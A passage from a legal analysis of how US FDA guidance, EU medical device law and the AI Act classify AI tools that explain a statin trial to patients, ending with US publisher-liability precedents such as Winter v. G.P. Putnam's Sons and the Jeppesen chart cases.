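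Lawyers disagreed about how much the FDA's updates had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called them incremental. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), Gonzalez and Newberger considered them more than minor and found it unusual that the FDA had not asked for public comment. They also asked whether the agency had put innovation ahead of patient safety, since an unvalidated risk score can mislead a doctor.

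The important sentence for patients did not change. The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January solely to remove a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The FDA's treatment of software for doctors and software for patients therefore differs more than before. A doctor can now receive a cardiovascular risk estimate from software on which the FDA does not enforce device requirements, but the agency has not said the same about software that gives the estimate to the patient.

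### Whether failing the exemption makes software a device

The FDA's sentence about patients goes further than the statute if it means that all decision support for patients is a device. The definition in section 201(h) requires a medical purpose, and section 520(o) can only remove software from that definition. Decision support for patients does not qualify for the exclusion for professionals, but it is still not a device unless it has a medical purpose.

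The FDA also reasons elsewhere that software outside the exclusions is a device only if it has a purpose in section 201(h). Its 2026 guidance treats software for analysing medical images or signals as a device if the maker also intends it for such a purpose. Retinal image analysis for controlling entry to a building has no such purpose, so it is not a device. In 2019, the FDA explained that software patients use to keep their own health records is outside section 201(h) itself, "not by operation of section 520(o)", provided it has no diagnostic or treatment purpose. The FDA also lists patient education as a non-device function, which it could not do if every function outside the exclusions were a device.

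The 2017 draft used the more careful wording "not excluded", which leaves open whether the software was ever included. The 2022 guidance has "meet the definition of a device" instead, with no explanation for the change.

The FDA can reasonably defend the sentence as correct for actual recommendations. It appears in the discussion of criterion 3, which concerns recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. A company that builds software to recommend treatments to patients plainly intends it for use in treatment, so the software meets the definition in section 201(h) regardless of the guidance.

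The word "support" is harder to interpret. The FDA says that software can meet criterion 3 by giving reference information about a disease to a professional, or by matching a patient's records to clinical guidelines. If those functions also "support" recommendations when the reader is a patient, the sentence covers much of what the FDA elsewhere calls patient education. The sentence and the list can both be right only if "support" means less for patients than for professionals, or if the sentence applies only to software with a medical purpose, which educational software lacks.

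FDA guidance does not bind the public, so a company could challenge this reading in court. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must interpret statutes themselves and cannot defer to an agency merely because its reading is reasonable. The company would still have to show that its tool had no medical purpose. That would be hard for a tool that recommends treatment and much easier for one that selects studies.

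### Reasons for treating patients differently

The main reason for the distinction is that most patients cannot check a recommendation the way a doctor can. A doctor who receives a list of statins can compare it with the guideline, notice that the program has overlooked a kidney problem, and draw on experience with similar patients. A patient may be able to read the same guideline without knowing which omission matters, so access to the evidence, which satisfies criterion 4 for a professional, may not help her much.

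Another reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on automated suggestions. In 2022 the FDA said this bias can lead users to follow incorrect advice or to fail to act because the system gave no prompt. It thought the bias was more likely when software gives one answer instead of several options, and stronger when the user has little time. In 2026 the FDA moved its discussion of the bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4 and dropped the passage about single answers, though it still considers the level of automation.

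The FDA developed its argument about automation bias for clinicians. The paper it cites, by M. L. Cummings (2004), was presented at an aeronautics conference and concerns time-critical decisions. Patients are probably at least as susceptible, since they have less knowledge to help them resist a wrong answer. But a woman considering a statin usually has weeks to think and can ask her doctor, so she isn't under the time pressure that strengthens the bias.

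There is a good case against a strict rule for patients. Patients already make decisions about their own treatment, and many will look for information whether or not a regulated product exists. The 2017 draft would have distinguished among products by letting makers avoid regulation if they gave explanations that patients could follow and check. A company could test whether patients do follow them, just as the FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that professionals can review a recommendation. The present guidance gives companies little regulatory benefit for providing such explanations or testing them.

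The rules can also favour the less useful explanation. A page stating that atorvastatin reduced cardiovascular events by 30% is general education, so a maker can publish it without risking regulation as a device. A woman with a 4% risk of such an event over six years would learn more from hearing that the drug might lower her risk by about one percentage point. But the tool has to analyse her data to tell her that, which brings it closer to being a device.

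The case for regulation is strongest when a patient can act on the output alone. In the United States, a patient needs a prescription to start atorvastatin, so a professional has a chance to catch bad advice, but she can stop taking it without asking anyone. The 2017 draft reflected this difference. It would have left alone a program that reminded patients to take a prescribed drug, but not one that recommended stopping the drug or changing the dose without a clinician's oversight, unless the drug's labelling recommended doing so. A rule based on what the patient can do next would fit the risk better than one based only on whether she holds a licence.

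### The five versions under US law

Version 1, the fixed summary of STAREE, is not a device. It resembles a reference work and is general patient education in the FDA's sense. Using a language model to draft it makes no difference, because the lists describe software by its purpose. If a statin manufacturer distributed the summary, the rules on drug labelling and promotion might apply, but those are separate from device law.

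Version 2 answers free-form questions about the trial, and it is probably not a device either. It fits better under patient education than among reference works, because it writes new text and the FDA describes reference works as electronic copies with "generic text search capabilities". Some questions could bring the tool under enforcement discretion. For example, the woman might ask whether atorvastatin interacts with a herbal remedy, and the FDA's enforcement discretion list includes programs that summarise the literature on such interactions. The FDA does not enforce device requirements for either category. The maker's main risk is that the tool will answer a user who asks "So should I take it?"

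The FDA's texts conflict over whether version 3, which selects evidence by the woman's age, sex and diagnoses, is a device. The FDA explicitly includes filtering by patient characteristics in patient education, so version 3 should not be a device. But it places software that reports drug interactions based on age, sex, diagnosis and medications under enforcement discretion, as something that may be a device. The FDA also lists software that matches a patient's information to the literature as a non-device function, but specifies that the reader is a health care professional who can review the basis for the output. If that condition is necessary, software that does the same matching for a patient would be a device.

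The best way to reconcile these texts is to look at the purpose of the selection. Version 3 organizes information, as a library does, if it presents "studies of people with diabetes" and explains why it chose them, but it starts to make recommendations if it ranks treatments by how well they suit the patient. The simple filter is most likely patient education. If it is a device, it resembles the low-risk functions for which the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements. It can still mislead by omission, because a patient who enters a diagnosis by mistake may never see the trial that applies to her.

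The conflict matters in practice for version 4, which relates the trial to the patient's own cholesterol, blood pressure and medication list. The tool cannot use the exclusion for displaying laboratory results, because it interprets them, or the exclusion for decision support, because its reader is a patient. It would also be hard to describe as mere education, because estimating her cardiovascular risk looks like a "clinical assessment". The FDA also placed risk prediction for professionals under enforcement discretion, which would be unnecessary if the agency thought the function was clearly not a device.

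But version 4 does not tell the patient what to do. The 2022 policy focuses on software that gives patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and the FDA says it will not enforce device requirements for software that helps them manage a condition without suggesting treatment. A maker could argue that an expected gain of four percentage points is information, not a suggestion. The FDA regulates the glucose program for analysing readings and sending an alert, which weakens this argument. Directive wording in the tool's explanation would weaken it further.

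The maker might also cite the FDA's example of preventive recommendations from established authorities. This would support the maker's case if the tool passed on a recognised body's recommendation for women of her age and risk. It would give much less support if the tool generated its own interpretation of what one trial means for her, because the conclusion would then come from the tool and not from an established authority. The example also mentions age, sex and behavioural risk factors but not laboratory values, although the words "such as" allow for other factors.

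Version 4 is therefore probably a device, and it is uncertain whether the FDA would enforce the requirements. A cautious maker could split it into legally safer parts that display the woman's results with general background, show studies filtered by age and diagnosis, and suggest questions for her doctor. Each part resembles something on the FDA's list of non-device functions. She would then have to combine the results and the studies herself, and would probably do it less accurately than a well-tested tool.

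Version 5 is a device that the FDA says it regulates. It tells a patient to start, stop or change a statin, which is a treatment recommendation based on that person's data. The warfarin program in the 2017 draft and the insulin program in the 2026 guidance both gave patients doses, and the FDA marked both for oversight. An instruction to a professional would also fail criterion 3, but the FDA might not enforce device requirements if only one option were clinically appropriate. It has made no such allowance for instructions to patients.

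## EU law: when explaining evidence is a medical purpose

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, whoever uses it. The FDA, by contrast, may treat the same software differently depending on whether a doctor or a patient reads its output. For a tool that explains medical evidence, it is hard to tell whether an explanation has a medical purpose or is merely about medicine.

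### The definition, and software for general purposes

Article 2(1) of the MDR (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, 2017) lists four groups of medical purposes. The first covers disease, from diagnosis and prevention to treatment and alleviation. The second covers injuries and disabilities in similar terms. The third is investigating, replacing or altering a part of the body or one of its processes, whether healthy or diseased. The fourth is providing information by examining specimens from the body, such as blood. A device must also not work mainly by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means, which excludes medicines from the definition.

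The MDR's list of medical purposes does not include education or explanation, but it does include "prediction" and "prognosis", which the previous directive did not mention. A tool that tells a woman how likely she is to have a heart attack in the next six years predicts disease in the ordinary sense of the word, even if its maker calls the result an explanation.

Recital 19, part of the MDR's introductory text, explains that software is a device when its manufacturer specifically intends it for one of the purposes listed in the definition. Software for general purposes is not a device, "even when used in a healthcare setting", so a hospital can plan its operations in an ordinary spreadsheet without the spreadsheet becoming a device.

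The recital doesn't define "general purposes", and its drafters are unlikely to have had in mind a program that both writes letters and interprets blood tests. A general-purpose chatbot fits the wording as long as its maker offers it for any subject and promotes no medical use. A health mode fits much less well, because the maker has built it for questions about health and describes it that way.

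### *Snitem*: the leaflet and the patient's own data

The leading case on medical software is *Snitem* (C-329/16), which the Fourth Chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 7 December 2017. In a law review, Minssen, Mimler and Mak call it the Court's first decision on whether stand-alone software is a medical device. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France challenged the requirement. If the software was a medical device and already had a CE mark, France could not demand a second approval.

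The Court applied two conditions, one about the software's objective and the other about its action. Philips's software compared data about a patient with the drugs a doctor was considering and warned of contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. Soulier Avocats, a French law firm, quotes the Court as saying that this gave the software "a specifically medical objective". The condition about action did not require the software to act directly in or on the human body, so it could be a device even though it only produced information.

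The Court contrasted this with software that only archives, collects or transmits data, and with programs that show the doctor the contraindications printed in the drug manufacturer's instructions. So a tool that displays the known interactions of atorvastatin is not a device, but one that checks them against a particular woman's list of medicines is. The second tool is a device even if it shows nearly the same text, because it determines which part of the leaflet applies to her.

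This is stricter than US policy, because the FDA uses enforcement discretion for some programs that report interactions based on a user's diagnosis and current medications.

*Snitem* also covers products that are only partly medical. Software with one function that uses patient data in this way is a device "in respect of that function", according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *EUCJ’s ruling on the classification of software as medical devices* (2017). The Court also repeated that general-purpose software does not become a device by being used in healthcare (paragraph 24, according to the Belgian legal news service Lexgo).

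In *Snitem*, doctors used software that looked for specific dangers, so the Court did not have to decide whether helping a patient understand a study is also a form of prevention or treatment.

### The official test, step by step

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of member state representatives and chaired by the European Commission, has published a test for deciding such cases. The current version, *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), revises MDCG 2019-11, published in October 2019. The revision came out on 17 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). The guidance is not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law, but it is the most detailed official text on the subject.

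The test has five steps.

1. Is the product software, meaning a set of instructions that processes input data and creates output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a device, software that drives a device, or one of certain non-medical products that the MDR also regulates? If so, it follows the rules for those products.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, communicate, simply search or losslessly compress them?
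4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose within the legal definition?

An explainer tool passes the first step and usually has nothing to do with the second, so its status depends on the other three.

The fourth step excludes most general explanation. The MDCG's examples of software that does not benefit individual patients include scientific literature, medical atlases and generic treatment pathways that are not directed to individual patients. These examples show that, for the MDCG, software benefits individual patients only when it works on a particular patient's case. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a patient benefits from reading a good summary of a trial.

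At the fifth step, decision support counts as a device. The MDCG describes it as tools that combine general medical information and algorithms with patient-specific data to give "healthcare professionals and/or users" recommendations, so tools used by patients are included. The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. The EU test has no similar provision, so a program that shows a doctor all its evidence is still a device.

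Risk is not part of the five steps either. The MDCG states that possible harm is not a criterion for deciding whether software is a device. It affects only the device's class. The EU has no counterpart to the FDA's published lists of low-risk devices for which the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements.

### Whether a generated summary is still a simple search

The third step was written with databases in mind. "Simple search" means retrieving records by matching their metadata, such as author or date, against search criteria, or retrieving information as a library does. By contrast, a language model that answers a question about STAREE writes sentences that appear in no existing record and selects what to leave out.

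The exception for lossless compression supports this reading. It covers only methods that allow the exact reconstruction of the original data. Nobody can reconstruct a trial report from a summary, or recover from it a side effect that the summary omits. By the MDCG's logic, a generated summary therefore goes beyond the permitted operations.

Under the 2025 guidance, a search that uses natural-language processing is no longer simple if it "contributes to achieving a medical purpose". This partly answers a maker who objects that its tool only finds and rewords passages, and that people now routinely search in ordinary language. The condition makes the third step somewhat circular, because whether a search is simple depends partly on the tool's purpose, which is the subject of step five. But it also means that sophisticated language processing alone doesn't turn a library search into a device.

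A tool that does not qualify as a simple search only moves on to the fourth step, which excludes an account of a trial for the general reader as scientific literature. Versions 1 and 2 are therefore excluded because neither concerns an individual patient. A maker would be mistaken to rely on the argument that summarising is a kind of searching, because that argument is weak and would be the only one left once the tool began to use the patient's data.

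Software that rewords a laboratory report is harder to classify. Software may be a device if it changes the representation of data "for a medical purpose", but not if it changes how data look for cosmetic or compatibility reasons. The MDCG does not consider software a device if it converts the units of laboratory results, plots them over time or compares them with limits the user has set, because the results are "available, readable and understandable without the intervention of the software".

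The EU is more lenient here than the FDA, which treats analysing data to flag an out-of-range result as a device function. But the EU's reasoning depends on the reader understanding the original result, and a patient who needs a tool to tell her what an LDL cholesterol of 160 mg/dL means does not understand it. For her, the EU probably draws the line close to where the FDA does, between explaining what LDL cholesterol is and interpreting her own value.

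A tool that explains only blood tests could well fall under a different EU law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on specimens and has its own risk classes, from A to D. The IVDR applies to medical software that draws its information solely from such tests. If the software combines them with other data, as version 4 combines cholesterol with blood pressure and a medication list, the maker has to weigh which data contribute most to the software's purpose. The MDCG's examples suggest that the MDR would govern a general cardiovascular risk tool.

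### Rule 11 and the step to class IIa

If software qualifies as a medical device, Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR sets its class in most cases. Software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decisions may cause a serious deterioration of someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration of someone's health. Software for monitoring physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I.

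The rule is based on the decision somebody makes with the software's help rather than on the software itself, because software rarely injures anyone directly. It does harm when a person acts on its wrong, incomplete or late information, and an explainer tool would do harm in the same way.

Little medical device software is left in class I. According to the MDCG, the rule's phrase about information for decisions describes how practically all medical device software works, so this part of the rule applies generally. The MDCG gives two examples of class I software: an app that supports conception by calculating a user's fertile days, and one that turns symbols into speech for people with a communication disorder. The law firm Bristows expected nearly all software devices to end up in class IIa or higher, whereas most had been in class I under the old directive. It thought the 2019 guidance softened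 this effect, mainly in how far above class IIa a product would be placed.

The MDCG offers a table for choosing among the higher risk classes. It adapted the table from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, whose categories the FDA also used in its abandoned 2019 draft.

| Patient's condition | Information treats or diagnoses | Information drives clinical management | Information only informs clinical management |
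|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Software that diagnoses an acute stroke from images is in class III. Cancer is a critical disease, but a program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is only in class IIa because the program just informs the doctor's decision. The table doesn't put any software in class I.

A notified body has to examine any device in class IIa or higher before sale. A company cannot avoid this by choosing a lower class. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that a device that went through the wrong procedure because it was misclassified does not meet the MDR's requirements, and Article 5 bars it from the market.

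The examination would be difficult for a tool built on a language model, because the MDCG wants a statement of intended purpose that covers every medical function and leaves no ambiguity about scope. Such a statement is easy to write for a calculator with six input fields, but the maker of a tool that accepts any question has to restrict the subjects it answers and then prove that the restriction holds. If patients are the users, the MDR adds safety requirements for devices used by lay people, and the instructions must explain when to consult a professional.

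### A skin app in Hamburg

A German case shows how broadly Rule 11 can apply. Patients used an app to photograph a skin problem, answer questions about their medical history and chat with a specialist, who examined the material later. The maker had CE-marked the app as a class I device, according to A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*. A competitor sought an interim order to stop the app's sale, arguing that it belonged in class IIa or higher.

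The Regional Court of Hamburg sided with the maker in January 2024. On 20 June 2024 the Higher Regional Court reversed that decision and ruled that the maker could not offer the app for its stated purpose unless the app was certified in class IIa, IIb or III (case 3 U 3/24, described in Taylor Wessing (2024) and CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*). A doctor made the diagnosis and the app only supplied the material for it, but this did not put the app in a lower class.

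The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, a German association of digital health companies, objected in *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen* (2024) that such software collects no data of its own and only forwards patients' data in a structured form. Lawyers warned in CMS's *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany* that such a broad reading could undermine the role of class I.

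The consultancy OpenRegulatory raises a more basic objection in *No, Telemedicine Software Is Not Class IIa Under The MDR*. The MDCG guidance lists telemedicine under communication systems, which are normally not devices, and neither the court nor the defendant mentioned this. The objection has some force, because under the 2025 version of the guidance, telemedicine that only transfers and displays information for monitoring, without interpreting it, still does not qualify as a device. However, the maker had already declared its app to be a device by putting a CE mark on it, so only the app's class remained in dispute.

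The ruling had limited practical effect on this app. In January 2025 the same court found no violation and so rejected an application to enforce it, and Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reported that a modified version was outside the ban. One interim ruling by a regional appeal court also doesn't settle the law for the EU.

For explainer tools, the ruling matters mainly at the second stage, when a tool that counts as a device is classified. If forwarding photographs to a dermatologist provides information for a diagnosis, then an analysis of how a trial applies to someone's cholesterol surely provides information for a treatment decision. A maker who concedes that such a tool is a device would have trouble keeping it in class I.

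### The five versions under EU law

The statin tool comes out as follows, with the US result from the previous section beside it.

| Version | Device in the EU? | Likely EU class | Position in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed summary | No | None | Not a device |
| 2. Free answers about the trial | Probably not | None | Probably not a device |
| 3. Evidence filtered by what she enters | Uncertain | IIa if a device | Probably patient education, otherwise likely enforcement discretion |
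| 4. Evidence applied to her results | Yes | IIa | Probably a device, enforcement uncertain |
| 5. Instruction | Yes | IIb, less probably IIa or III | Device under oversight |

Version 1 is scientific literature in a simpler form. The language model was used before publication, and every reader receives the same page of text.

Version 2 does more than a simple search because it generates text, but that text describes the trial, not the woman. It remains outside the MDR if the maker presents it as a way to understand research. As in the United States, its status is least secure when a user asks whether she should take the drug. A single such question doesn't change the maker's intended purpose, but an advertisement built around that question would.

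Version 3 may or may not be a regulated device. Choosing studies of women over 70 with diabetes means matching metadata against search criteria, and a research database could do the same without becoming a regulated product. But the tool also uses the woman's own diagnoses to select what is relevant to her, which resembles the comparison of patient data with drug information in *Snitem*. Much would depend on the design. If she sets the filters herself and can see and change them, she is searching. If the tool instead selects evidence for her from a health profile she fills in, it is working on her individual case, and its maker would have to argue that selecting evidence is not a medical purpose.

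This kind of uncertainty matters more in the EU than in the United States, where the FDA would probably leave version 3 unregulated even if it were a device. In the EU, the maker either has no obligations under the MDR or needs a notified body, and it must decide which applies before selling the product.

There is much less doubt that version 4 is a device. One of the MDCG's examples of a device is an app that gives the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease "from data input by a lay user". Version 4 estimates that kind of risk and how atorvastatin would change it. It also combines general medical information with patient-specific data, as decision support does. The legal definition of a device includes prediction, with or without a recommendation. The maker might still argue that version 4 only explains and does not recommend, which has some support because the MDCG's description of decision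 support mentions recommendations.

The tool is probably class IIa because it only informs a decision, and the right-hand column of the table gives IIa for every condition. Rule 11, read literally, could put it in a higher class, since someone who wrongly declines a statin may have a stroke. But the MDCG interprets the higher classes as applying only when wrong information is "reasonably likely" to lead to such harm. For the woman with a 15% risk over six years, giving up the drug would raise her chance of an event by about four percentage points. Most people would not call a stroke a reasonably likely result of that decision, though a cautious notified body might want to discuss it.

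Version 5 makes the decision itself, like the apps in the MDCG's examples that recommend insulin doses to patients or calculate doses of blood thinners. If preventing heart attacks and strokes counts as managing a serious condition, the table puts it in class IIb. There would be a good case for class III if a tool told patients who had just had a heart attack to stop their medication.

A cautious maker might split version 4 into separate parts in the United States, but this would be harder to defend in the EU. A product can have medical and non-medical modules, and only the medical ones need a CE mark. But the MDCG warns manufacturers against excluding a non-medical function from the intended purpose if the medical function needs it, and tells them to assess how the parts work together. If the maker designed the parts so that the woman could combine them into a personal estimate, and told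 her so, the split would probably not help.

US and EU law are fairly similar in which patient tools they treat as devices. They differ more on tools for doctors. The same cardiovascular risk calculator may be exempt or not subject to enforcement in the United States but need assessment by a notified body in the EU. OpenAI had not brought ChatGPT Health to Europe by mid-November 2026.

### What the AI Act adds

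The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds to the duties in the MDR, and its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, and if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes both the MDR and the IVDR. An AI tool that Rule 11 places in class IIa is therefore high-risk, while an ordinary class I device is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

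The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training and test data, document it, and design it to keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. The MDR already requires much of this, but the requirements on data and logs go further. Human oversight is hard to imagine in a tool for home use, where the only person present is the patient who needed the explanation.

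Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which apply to the model and not to products built on it. Since August 2025 they have had to document new models, give information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties do not include a clinical evaluation. A start-up that builds version 4 on another company's model is responsible for the high-risk system and depends on the information the model's developer supplies.

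Chatbots must also make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty would cover versions 2 to 5 if they hold a conversation with the user. The Act requires disclosure when AI generates published text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Version 1 has an editor, so it would be exempt. A notice that an answer comes from AI may make readers more careful, but it does not help them tell whether the answer is right.

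### Two reforms under way

Both the AI Act and the MDR are changing. The AI Act's high-risk duties for AI in regulated products were due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would delay them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. EU negotiators reached an agreement in May 2026 that postpones the timetable and removes some double regulation, according to *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* by the Brussels lawyer Wery (2026). The delay gives the maker of version 4 more time to prepare the logs and data controls required by the AI Act, but it doesn't postpone the need for a certificate under the MDR, which already applies in full.

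The second, more fundamental reform is a revision of the MDR and the IVDR, which the European Commission (2025) proposed on 16 December 2025. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* reports that commentators have concentrated on its relaxed classification rules for certain devices, the end of fixed five-year recertification, new routes for breakthrough products and more predictable timelines at notified bodies.

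The proposal would also move the two device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Most of the Act's high-risk duties do not apply directly to products under Section B, and the Commission has to build them into the rules for those products. A device maker would then deal with one set of requirements, whose content would depend on what the Commission later wrote into it.

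A softer Rule 11 could have a larger effect on explainer tools than either change to the AI Act. If it put version 4 in class I, the maker could declare that the tool met the rules without review by a notified body. The tool would also not be high-risk AI, because that status depends on the notified body's assessment. The case for a lower class is reasonable for software that forwards photographs to a dermatologist, who can see when a picture is too blurred to use. It is weaker for a tool that estimates a drug's benefit for a patient, who is unlikely to notice a wrong estimate.

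The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The full Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before it becomes law. Until they do, Rule 11 applies as it stands, and the maker of version 4 needs a certificate from a notified body.

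## US publisher liability: when wrong information counts as a defective product

A patient harmed by a tool's wrong explanation can sue the company behind the tool, whether or not it is a medical device. In the United States, such a suit rests mostly on state law. The closest precedents concern a mushroom guide, a nursing textbook, charts for pilots and the leaflets that pharmacies hand out with prescriptions.

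### Negligence and strict liability

To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Suits over published information often fail because courts have generally held that publishers owe readers no duty of care.

Most states follow some version of the strict liability rule in section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user" must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the business took all possible care.

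Suppose an explainer tool leaves muscle damage out of its answer about a statin's side effects, and a patient ignores her symptoms until she needs hospital treatment. If she sues for negligence, she has to find out how the company tested the tool and persuade a jury that a careful company would have caught the omission. Under strict liability, she has to prove that the tool was defective. California courts consider a design defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Both tests apply only if what harmed her counts as a product.

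### The mushroom guide

The leading case on whether information is a product is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, which the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit decided in 1991. The two plaintiffs had bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to help them find edible wild species. In 1988 they relied on its descriptions, ate mushrooms they had picked and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book gave misleading information about how to identify the deadliest mushrooms.

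They sued Putnam, the book's American publisher. Two British authors had written the book, and Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher to sell in the United States. Putnam had not edited it. The trial court ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, upheld that ruling.

On strict liability, the court distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. The Restatement's examples of products were all physical, such as tires, cars and insecticides. The court also thought that strict liability would do more harm when applied to ideas. Society tolerates the risk that it will make car makers innovate less, but it may lead authors not to write at all. Sneed quoted a New York judge who had asked whether anyone would still write about cutting trees or keeping bees.

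The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that teach a physical activity and that people use while doing something inherently dangerous. The court considered the limit illusory because ideas are so often linked to action. It did not want to decide why strict liability should apply to a book on how to exercise properly but not to one on how to live a good life.

The negligence claim failed because Putnam had no duty to investigate whether the book was accurate. The court held that being a publisher did not in itself create such a duty, and other courts had uniformly refused to impose one. A publisher could take on the duty voluntarily, as *Good Housekeeping* magazine had done in an earlier case when it examined a product and gave it a seal of approval.

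Finally, the plaintiffs argued that Putnam should at least have printed a warning. The court disagreed. Putnam could not have known what to write in a warning that the book was incomplete without checking the contents, which the court had just said it need not do. A notice that nobody had checked the book was unnecessary because publishers do not guarantee accuracy.

The court's reasoning on strict liability applies to any book, whoever wrote it. Its reasoning on negligence depends much more on the fact that Putnam was selling other people's work, and it does not settle what duty the authors would have owed their readers.

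### Medical books

Courts have applied the same rule to medical information. Brenda Jones, a nursing student, consulted a nursing textbook, treated her constipation with a hydrogen peroxide enema, and was injured. She claimed the recommended treatment was wrong and the book gave no warning of the risks. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* (1988), the federal trial court in Maryland ruled for the publisher on both negligence and strict liability. The court found no case that had extended section 402A to ideas in books, and thought doing so could inhibit free expression.

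Jones had argued that Lippincott was effectively a co-author, so the judge looked closely at the editing. One editor had read the book for clarity and organization, suggested expanding some subjects and proposed new titles. A copy editor had also worked on it. But nobody at Lippincott had researched the constipation section, checked it for accuracy or made suggestions about it. So the publisher had not taken responsibility for the treatment advice.

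The judge left open two possibilities that matter for language models. The first is that a publisher can be liable for what its own employees write. The second is that an author can be liable, though the judge called authors' liability "not firmly defined". It would depend on the type of publication, the intended audience, whether the error caused the harm, and whether the harm was foreseeable. Jones had also sued the author of the section, but Lippincott's motion did not require the judge to decide that claim.

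Other plaintiffs have lost suits over a diet book whose reader died of complications, a misstatement in a Planned Parenthood leaflet on contraception, and a drug warning missing from the *Physicians' Desk Reference*, a drug guide for doctors. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under EU product liability rules in *KRONE-Verlag* (2021), a case about a newspaper's health column.

### Charts as products

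The mushroom collectors' best argument relied on cases about charts for pilots, in which courts had treated printed information as a product. Jeppesen, the defendant, published charts for landing by instruments when visibility is poor. According to Quimbee's study aid for law students, *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*, a Bonanza Airlines plane crashed on approach to Las Vegas while its crew was using one of the charts, killing everyone on board. The airline's insurer settled with the families and then sued Jeppesen.

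In 1981 the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Las Vegas chart was defective even though its figures were correct. The defect was that its drawings of the approach from above and from the side appeared to have the same scale, although one covered 15 miles and the other three. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the Second Circuit considered a chart that wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at an airport in West Virginia. Jeppesen argued that it provided a service, but the court held that charts it mass-produced and sold to pilots were products.

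*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) extended strict liability to a chart that accurately showed a faulty landing procedure. The US government had designed the procedure, but the Ninth Circuit upheld Jeppesen's liability because the company had turned the government's text into a graphic product of its own.

In *Winter*, the collectors argued that their mushroom guide was like a chart because both described natural features for people doing something dangerous. Sneed answered that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, while the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. A compass is defective if it explodes in someone's hand, but also if it malfunctions and leads its owner over a cliff. He added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be another such tool.

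The distinction between charts and the mushroom book is weaker than the opinion suggests, since someone matching a mushroom to a picture is also using the book as a tool. The better reason for treating charts differently is that a pilot in cloud must follow one within minutes and can't check it against the ground, while a reader who is unsure of a mushroom can decide not to eat it.

In *Aetna*, the chart's presentation was defective even though every number on it was right. An explainer tool could mislead in much the same way if it prominently displayed STAREE's 30% reduction in cardiovascular events next to side effects expressed per thousand patients. *Brocklesby* would be worse for the tool's maker, because a tool treated like a chart could be defective even if it accurately restated a faulty guideline.

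### Two drug leaflets

The closest precedents come from California, where patients sued over the leaflets that pharmacies hand out with prescriptions. These leaflets put official drug information into everyday language, much as an explainer tool does when it answers questions about a drug. The FDA neither reviews nor regulates the leaflets, though it requires manufacturers to provide separate medication guides for some drugs.

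*Rivera v. First Databank, Inc* (2010) concerned Bruce Rivera, who killed himself shortly after starting the antidepressant Paxil. His family sued First DataBank, which had published the leaflet he received from a Costco pharmacy. They alleged that the leaflet should have included the FDA's black-box warning about suicide, the agency's most prominent kind of warning, and that it buried the suicide warnings it did contain in fine print. They claimed negligence and breach of contract, but not product liability.

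First DataBank asked the court to strike the claims under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants end weak suits over protected speech early. The trial court refused, but the appeals court reversed. It held that the leaflet was speech on a matter of public interest and that the family had not shown that First DataBank owed them a duty. First DataBank did not make or dispense Paxil, and no law required it to publish the leaflet. The leaflet also told patients to read the official guide and consult a professional.

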